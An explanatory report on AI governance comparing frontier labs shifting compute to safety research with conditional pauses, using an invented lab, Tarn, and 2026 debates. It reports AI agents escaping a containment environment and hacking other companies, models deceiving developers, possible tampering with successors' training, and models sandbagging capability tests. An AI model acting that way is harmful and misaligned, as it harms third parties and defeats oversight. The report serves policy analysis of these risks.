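# Shifting AI research labor to safety, compared with conditional pauses

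## Automated AI research and the two ways to hold it back

Frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to do much of the research behind the next ones. This speeds up the work, so a lab may build a dangerous model before anyone knows how to control it. A lab can respond with either of two policies. It can shift a growing share of its AI research labor from making models stronger to making them safe, or it can promise to stop training or releasing models once a stated warning sign appears and to resume only when stated protections are in place. The first policy is milder and takes effect early, while the second is far more demanding but only takes effect once the warning sign appears.

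### How AI research feeds on itself

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI development into two kinds of work. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep them running and assemble data. Automated research labor is any of this work done by an AI system.

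Engineering was the first part of AI research to be automated. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects that the real figure was somewhat lower.

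Claude had also begun to do the scientists' part. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

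Choosing a research direction remained the models' main weakness. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. A judge model preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

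The feedback arises because the models this research produces also do the research. A lab trains a model and sets many copies of it to work on a successor, which arrives sooner as a result. The successor is better at research, so the next round goes faster still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a formal model of this loop. It follows a lab through a takeoff period, the months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and by its end a given amount of computing power yields research ten times as fast as at the start. Both numbers are assumptions of the scenario, but they illustrate the speedup that people in the field fear.

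Several factors could limit this acceleration. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used past data to compare these diminishing returns with the speedup from AI improving its own software. If a doubling of research effort has more than doubled the efficiency of AI software, the speedup will outweigh the diminishing returns, and progress will accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought judged that this condition probably holds. It also identified two constraints. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. If experiments and training runs take up half the time and do not get any shorter, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Forethought argues that better algorithms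 shorten the experiments and training runs too. Anthropic had already run into another bottleneck, since its staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

At the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, the experts with firm opinions fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards nearly full automation, and the other expected an early plateau. The evidence since then favors the first camp so far. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on a long investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was advancing at about twice its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating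 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

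Toner and colleagues describe two ways the acceleration raises the danger. First, people understand and check less of the research as AI systems do more of it, so a flaw in a model's goals can pass unnoticed into its successor. Second, everyone from the lab's staff to legislators has less time to react to each new capability.

### One pool of chips, three uses

A lab's compute is the work its specialized chips can do. Gan distinguishes three uses for it. Some chips run finished models that answer questions or write code for paying customers. Others are used for capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The rest are used for safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm or escape human control. These uses compete because a chip can do only one at a time. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

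In Gan's reference case, the lab uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Actual labs may use a larger share for research. By Gan's reading, one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers.

Tarn, an invented AI lab used here as an example, has 100,000 chips. It divides them as in Gan's reference case, with 45,000 for customers, 50,000 for capability research and 5,000 for safety research.

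An AI researcher is a running copy of a model, and running it takes chips. Tarn can therefore expand its research staff in an afternoon by assigning more chips to agents. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute in their 800 hours on the supervision problem, or about $22.50 an hour. Because adding labor means adding compute, people in the debate often use both words for the same budget, and a promise about one sounds like a promise about the other.

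The two differ because research needs experiments as well as researchers. Parrack (2026) observes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that extra compute lets a lab run both more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, and only the researchers are labor. Suppose that 10,000 of Tarn's 50,000 capability chips run agents, and the other 40,000 run the experiments and training runs that the agents design. Safety research splits its 5,000 chips in the same proportion, so 1,000 of them run agents. Tarn then reassigns half of its capability agents, along with the 5,000 chips they run on, to safety. Safety research now has 6,000 of the 11,000 agent chips, or 55% of the lab's automated research labor, but only 10,000 of the 55,000 research chips, or 18% of research compute. Capability research has lost half its agents but kept all its experiment chips. If experiments were already the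 scarcer input, as skeptics of runaway progress believe, capability research may hardly slow down.

A promise about labor can thus sound much bigger than it is. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid this problem by counting both inputs together. They classify experiments, training runs and the internal agents that support them as capability compute. Any such count leaves out human staff, who still set directions and judge results, and whose number does not increase when chips are reassigned.

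### The two policies

Tarn could adopt a reallocation schedule, promising to raise safety research from 5% of its compute to 15% once its models can do all its software engineering, and to 30% once they outperform its best researchers. The extra compute comes from capability research, which shrinks from 50% of the total to 40% and then to 25%, but never stops.

Tarn could instead adopt a conditional pause and promise to stop training stronger models if a specified trigger occurs, such as testers catching a model disabling its monitoring software. The halt would last until Tarn could show that specified safeguards work. If the trigger never occurs, Tarn never has to slow down.

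Both are forms of pacing, meaning any deliberate measure that delays the arrival of AI of a given capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sorts such measures by whether they depend on a condition. A flat 10% cap on the compute for AI research throughout the takeoff period is unconditional, while a halt after a failed risk assessment is conditional and may apply to one company but not another. Lifland treats the distinction as a spectrum. Tarn's schedule falls between the two ends because the size of each step is fixed in advance but its date depends on what the models can do.

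A large enough reallocation of compute also comes close to a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists a temporary pause alongside minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and notes that a customer minimum of 100% amounts to a pause. A company under that rule could not train new models but could still earn money from its existing ones, so its chips could stay in use during the pause. Unlike reallocation, a conditional pause also needs a trigger and a condition for ending it.

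### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

Anthropic's June report also described three possible futures: one in which the trend stalls, one in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction, and one in which AI systems build their own successors unaided. Anthropic thought the first unlikely and believed the industry was heading into the second. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It was less enthusiastic about pausing alone, writing that a single lab could do so immediately but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

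On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of the closed environment meant to contain them while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Once online, they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. A leading lab thus paused in response to a warning sign, but only after its agents had hacked other companies.

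A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warn that capabilities could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

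The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this restraint made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objected that the letter downplayed that threat. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the objection and sets out his own position, which includes both of Tarn's options. He writes that even before the OpenAI incident, he wanted labs to move resources into safety work, and he wanted rules that would make a lab pause if it could not meet safety requirements. He opposed a general slowdown at that stage as premature.

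In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that investing in safety is no longer enough by itself and that capabilities must also advance more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing part in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar flaws and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

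The essay also explains why Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to show the failures that matter, such as serious deception, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Current models do show these failures, so researchers can study them. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a delay depends on the safety work done during it. The argument does not settle whether a lab should create the delay by running capability research on fewer chips or by waiting at checkpoints until a model passes. Amodei rules out a general halt, and in November called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

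In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies to Tarn under either policy, because Tarn would write its own schedule or choose its own trigger.

The choice between the policies depends on four questions. Does moving part of a lab's research effort to safety slow capabilities enough to matter, even as the researchers still working on capabilities keep getting better? Does it lower the risk of catastrophe enough, or are there dangers that only a pause can contain? Which commitment is a company more likely to make, and to keep once it costs money? Can a lab commit to both, or does promising to shift research become a reason to put off promising to pause?

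## Commitments to halt when a danger threshold is reached

A conditional pause has four parts: a trigger, a list of activities that stop, the safeguards that allow them to resume, and a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguards work. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls a company's promise to pause in this way an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company delays release or development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president.

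### An example in four parts

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that could do the job of an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model.

The trigger in this example is a model capable enough that its advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject.

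Nobody can test for this directly, because the test would involve real weapons. Testers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty and compare those who had the model's help with those who did not. Most testers use a quicker method, such as asking the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than coaching a novice through the practical work, so a model can do well without having reached the trigger. A model that does badly is probably well short of it, though better prompting, extra training or new tools sometimes bring out abilities that the first test missed. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the protections required once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

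Once a model reaches the trigger, a company without adequate protections is not allowed to release or even store it. Karnofsky expects the company would in practice have to pause development as soon as it saw warning signs.

Other commitments halt fewer activities. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could not release a model that still rated "high" for danger after all protections, but it could keep developing it unless the rating was "critical". In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) lists another option, blocking a model's use inside the company.

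This choice matters a great deal for a lab with automated researchers. Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, finds that its newest model is dangerous. If Tarn only withholds the model from customers, it can still use thousands of copies to develop a successor. If it also blocks internal use, its older models continue the research more slowly. Tarn stops producing stronger models only if it halts training as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond release: a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training, or start running unauthorized copies of itself, long before any customer used it.

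In Karnofsky's example, the company can end the halt once it has two safeguards in place. It must offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and it must make it highly unlikely that terrorists will steal the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and train away its refusals. A "red team" tests the first safeguard by trying to break it, and the company may count it as sufficient only if the team fails. For the second, the research organization RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attackers.

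In 2024, companies mostly judged for themselves whether they had reached a threshold, although some had promised to involve their boards and seek outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and wanted qualified outside auditors and eventually regulation. Until then, a company could include an escape clause that freed it from its commitment if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, argues that those who judge need the same access as employees. The problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught it.

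The parts of a conditional pause help show how much a promise commits a company to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken alone, that statement lacks most parts of a conditional pause. It does not specify what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop or what would let work resume, and Anthropic is the only judge.

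### Unconditional pauses and bans

An unconditional pause does not depend on a warning sign. For example, governments might forbid anyone to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, whatever tests of the new model would show. Such a pause can be temporary and last until other rules replace it. A permanent ban would also stop work on new model designs, training methods and perhaps better chips, because progress in any of these would make the ban harder to enforce.

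In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, supporters of conditional pauses argued that a later halt would be more useful. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study, and clearer evidence of danger would make governments and companies willing to pause for longer. A conditional pause would also be easier to adopt, since nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. Supporters conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and has fewer details to manipulate. They also saw that a conditional pause might start too late, but thought a cautious trigger could make this risk tiny. For instance, a lab might halt once a model passed about ten tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

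The argument about timing is weaker in 2026 if, as Amodei argues, current models already show the failures that researchers need to study. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a trigger, partly to show China that the US is serious. The pause would be followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Lifland thinks companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

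### The argument for waiting

The first premise of the case for conditional pauses is that they place no burden on a company until danger appears. This is nearly true, but the company must pay for testing and must develop safeguards in advance to avoid a long halt. Karnofsky counts that preparation as a benefit, because a company that expects a dangerous capability in a few years knows which protections to work on now. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time. A good conditional commitment therefore moves some effort to safety before any pause.

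The second premise is that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon think it will bring strong protections soon, while those who expect them late or never think it will require little more than some tests. The essay *We're not ready* puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, argues that adequate protections could not realistically be ready by then, and states a preference for a worldwide pause now. It nevertheless argues for steps that also make sense to people who reject these views.

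However, agreement on a distant trigger can break down as the trigger approaches. A lab writing its commitments in 2020 might well have promised to halt if a model deceived its developers. Models have since deceived their developers, and development has continued. People who agree that a lab should stop when a model is dangerous may still disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous, and by then much more money depends on the answer.

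The third premise is that a conditional pause ties the speed of development to the state of safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the observation that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough of it at each stage. A fixed delay may be too short if the safety problem is hard, or too long if it is easy, whereas a conditional pause lasts until the safeguards are ready. It also rewards good safety research, since the lab with the best protections can go ahead first. Karnofsky describes this as a "race to the top". Both advantages require a judge who can tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

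### Westover's case against pacing by safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a model is safe to train or use in a given way. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof to the company. In Karnofsky's example, work continues until tests suggest danger, whereas under a safety-case rule the company may deploy a model only after it has argued convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it addresses their concerns. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project on November 30, 2026, argues against relying on this method in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

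Westover argues that committing to halt at a danger threshold means halting too late, and compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

Karnofsky's buffer is one reply, since it would have a lab stop some distance before the danger threshold. But the buffer is a gap in ability, so the time it gives a lab depends on how fast ability grows. Suppose a lab would take six months to cross the buffer at the old pace of research. At twice that pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would take three months. At ten times the pace, which Gan's scenario reaches at the end of the takeoff period, it would take about 18 days. A buffer that was ample in 2024 could be far too small by the time a lab needs it.

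Blocking internal use is a better reply, because a model that cannot work on its successor does not speed up research while auditors examine it. annawang proposes that a company may use a new version of a model internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This gives the auditors time before the model can do damage as a researcher. The lab's older models could still continue the work, and annawang deliberately lets training continue too. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

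A late halt is also hard to sustain when rivals are close behind. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* by CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. International agreement could extend the pause, but Westover doubts that countries could negotiate one at the last minute. Westover also thinks that a promise to stop later does little to persuade other countries, whereas stopping now requires a sacrifice and so shows that a company means it. The first premise of the case for conditional pauses is that the promise requires no sacrifice today, but this also makes it weak evidence of what a company will do.

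Labs have shown that they can slow down after a warning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, after a series of incidents. But they slowed down only after the incidents had happened, and Westover fears that worse incidents will also happen before labs respond.

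A commitment to halt dangerous deployments does not prevent theft. Westover imagines a magic box that determines with certainty whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. A company that used the box to block every dangerous deployment would still be discovering better ways to build AI. If its security were poor, another state or a criminal group could steal those methods and build the dangerous model itself, in which case the company's caution about its own deployments would achieve little.

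This objection applies to a narrow safety case more than to conditional pauses in general. Karnofsky's example already includes protection against theft, but only for the weights of a model that has reached the trigger, not for the research behind it. A commitment could cover both. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that labs should pause further progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. He warns that otherwise China could steal a superintelligent model during its development, and the labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. His proposed halt would also end once a safeguard is in place, but the safeguard is security and the halt would start now. Westover accepts that poor security alone does not settle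 when to pause, because labs might do better to continue until their models can help secure their systems, and pause then.

Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm. A company can often show that a weak model is safe because it lacks that ability, and Karnofsky's biology and chemistry questions support that kind of argument. Once a model has the ability, the company has to show that the model will not use it, or that the company's controls would stop the model. Westover believes nobody knows how to do this, even in theory.

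Cotra, who works at METR, came to a similar view of the evidence in September. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that stronger models will try to weaken human control or take over. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on them. Cotra thinks outside groups have a valuable role in checking safety claims, but that the science must come first.

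Karnofsky conceded much of this in advance. His 2024 paper describes if-then commitments as experiments and prototypes, and warns that they may not be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years. He also accepts that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out dangerous capabilities in a model.

A defender could reply that the lack of a convincing safety case is a reason to halt, as the rule requires. If auditors held firm, the method would be very strict, and Westover lists an overly long pause among its possible faults. Such a pause could delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build powerful AI first. The reply succeeds only if auditors do hold firm, which is what Westover is most pessimistic about.

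Without agreed standards, auditors have to rely on judgment. Safety cases will be long, confusing and controversial, and auditors will face great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Regulators might also favor some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety. Conditional pauses discourage companies from testing their models on tasks where the models might behave badly, because a bad result could lead to a halt. People outside the labs would then know less about what the models can do.

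Outside judges with real power are the obvious remedy. Requiring a red team to fail before the company can proceed leaves less room for a generous reading than asking an auditor to weigh a long document. Evaluators with an employee's access could also run tests that a company would prefer to avoid. These measures reduce the problem of judgment but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide whether the red team tried hard enough. Companies can also change their promises before anyone has to apply them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the lead author on Anthropic's 2026 policy, acknowledges that the company has moved away from giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

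Ideally, Westover would have a competent body keep deciding how much AI research is safe to do. Since nobody could agree on or legislate for that, Westover prefers rules that require less judgment for now. The US might forbid companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, or limit compute for AI research to 10% of what they spend on compute at the end of 2026, or to zero. An auditor can check a model's age or a compute budget without knowing whether the model is safe. However, these rules apply equally whether the next model is harmless or catastrophic. Westover accepts this drawback, seeing the summer's hacks and the labs' security failures as enough evidence already that full speed is unsafe.

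### A common limit on perplexity

A conditional pause could avoid some of these disputes by using a measurement as its trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that labs should track how well their models predict text, since progress on prediction underlies most of what models can do.

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. To measure the result, testers give the model text that it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

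L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability given to the first correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower scores are better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the test text was computer code kept out of the training data.

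*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Labs would jointly promise not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Further limits would follow. Pachocki does not specify the exact limit or who would judge whether a lab had met the milestone.

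One difficulty is comparing labs, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up to 900 for both. If the first model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average per token is 0.90. If the second splits it into 1,300, its average is 0.69, and it appears to be at the limit already. Davidmanheim objected that a naive rule would therefore be unfair to Anthropic. Defenders of the proposal answered that the correction is easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider this a minor problem, because a neutral third party could test every lab's models on the same data.

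A more serious weakness is that the limit covers only pre-training. Labs improve a model further in post-training, for example by having it practice long chains of reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have stopped little of it. Pre-training has since become important again, with a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

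Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this gap from open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially if the limit pushed labs to put all their effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build still more capable systems under the limit.

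Labs could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it never reaches the limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. A lab could also change its training method for honest reasons and make the score hard to interpret. Even so, Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

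Even when a numerical threshold triggers a halt, deciding when to end it can still require judgment. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's milestone is more specific than a general demand for safety, but someone would still have to decide whether a new monitoring method worked.

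Stein-Perlman also objects that labs would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, building up a stock of unused progress called an overhang. Someone could steal it, or a lab could use it all at once when the limit ended and return close to its original path. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay leaves more time for safety work and the labs might lift the limit gradually. They would much prefer it with a restriction on research into pre-training methods. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, including shifting compute to safety research, since a lab can later move its chips back.

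## What it means to raise the safety share, and how the share is measured

A lab can shift research to safety without proving that its next model is safe, but it must say exactly what it is shifting. A promise to use 20% of compute for safety research could cut a lab's capability research by almost a third or not at all. A reallocation schedule must therefore specify what the percentage is a share of, which use of the compute shrinks, and when each increase takes effect.

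### The base of the percentage

Tarn starts with 5,000 chips in safety research, which is 5% of all its compute but 9% of its research compute. Research compute excludes the chips that serve customers. The later steps in its schedule, 15% and 30% of all compute, are 27% and 55% of research compute. At the 30% step, Tarn could truthfully announce that most of its research compute went to safety, while 70% of all its compute went to other uses.

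The base can also be a fixed stock of chips. Gan notes that OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% applied to the compute the company had secured by then. Such a pledge becomes a smaller share of the lab's total compute as the lab buys more chips. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so 20% of today's stock would be 5% of the stock a year from now.

Growth in a company's compute can also cancel out a cut to capability research's share. Suppose Tarn lowers that share from 50% to 25% over six months, while its stock doubles to 200,000 chips. Capability research still has 50,000 chips, as many as before. To reduce that number, Tarn would have to lower the share faster than its stock grows. Westover's proposed limit avoids this because it is 10% of a fixed base, what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026.

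### Who gives up the compute

Gan distinguishes between taking extra safety compute from customers and taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, capability research keeps its share and every new capability arrives on its original date, whereas if it comes from capability research, customers keep their share and the frontier advances more slowly. Suppose Tarn promises a safety floor, a minimum share for safety research, of 20% of its compute, and needs 15,000 more chips to meet it. It could take them from customers, leaving them with 30,000, or from capability research, leaving it with 35,000. Either choice would keep the promise, so a safety floor alone guarantees more safety research but doesn't guarantee a slowdown.

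Dean and Larsen give an example in which capability research loses resources, most of which go to customers. They call research that does little to improve capabilities "non-capabilities R&D", which is close to what people in this debate usually mean by safety research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service whose results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
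| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the customer service that feeds into training as capability compute, so their capability total falls from 66% to 20%.

Non-capability research goes from 4 of 68 points of research compute, about 6%, to 11 of 30, about 37%. The share rises sixfold, but safety researchers get less than three times the compute they had before. Much of the increase comes from the fall in capability research. If the company had given safety research no extra compute, safety's share of research compute would still have risen to 17%.

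Of the 46 percentage points of compute that the company takes from capability uses, 32 go to customers, 7 to safety research and 7 to the misuse classifiers. The example therefore shows a large slowdown with a moderate boost to safety research. If safety research had received all 46 points, it would have half of the company's compute and 72% of its research compute. AI Futures Project explains that a plan might favor customers because the company can keep earning revenue from chips that no longer do research. If a lab announced only that safety's share of research compute rose from 6% to 37%, it would leave out that most of the reallocated compute went to customers.

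The 6% starting point is realistic for at least one lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. Research driven by AI took about 12%. If that 12% roughly covers the chips that run research agents, a promise about agents alone would affect only about an eighth of that compute.

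Anthropic also warned against reading the safety figure as a measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. A safety team could therefore double its staff or its useful results without much change in its share of compute. The share is more informative about capability research, which needs a great deal of compute at the frontier.

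### When the share goes up

The simplest schedule uses calendar dates. Tarn could raise its safety share by five percentage points every quarter, and anyone could check whether it had done so on time. But if capabilities grew faster than Tarn expected, the increases would come too late.

Tarn's own schedule uses capability milestones instead. AI Futures Project also favors strict limits from about the first milestone, the full automation of software engineering. It calls this Automated Coder and defines it as the stage at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. A schedule tied to capabilities tightens as models become more dangerous, while a constant share adds most of its extra time when models are still relatively weak, which AI Futures Project considers less valuable time.

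Tying the safety share to capability milestones raises some of the same problems as setting triggers for a conditional pause. AI Futures Project fears that by the time people agree that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. The group wants the government to track capabilities with a combined measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the required shares as capabilities change. A company could try to delay the next increase by making its models deliberately underperform on the tests. Auditors could respond by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which would tend to bring out the hidden ability. They could also use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly. Disputes about a milestone should be less bitter than disputes about a full halt, because each one concerns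 only a few percentage points of compute.

AI Futures Project would use a different schedule for safety research itself. Companies would first have to devote about 5% of compute to it, a share small enough that little would be lost even if they effectively used it all for capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until this compute seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the requirement to perhaps 25%.

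### Caps, floors and waiting periods

A capability compute cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen use 15% when they estimate how much delay such a cap would cause. Unlike a safety floor, a cap does not require any safety research. Tarn could comply with a 15% cap by giving all 35,000 displaced chips to customers.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, proposes that companies be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Companies could instead donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. Together, the two minimums would limit capability research to at most 5% of compute and shift the compute this frees to customers and safety research.

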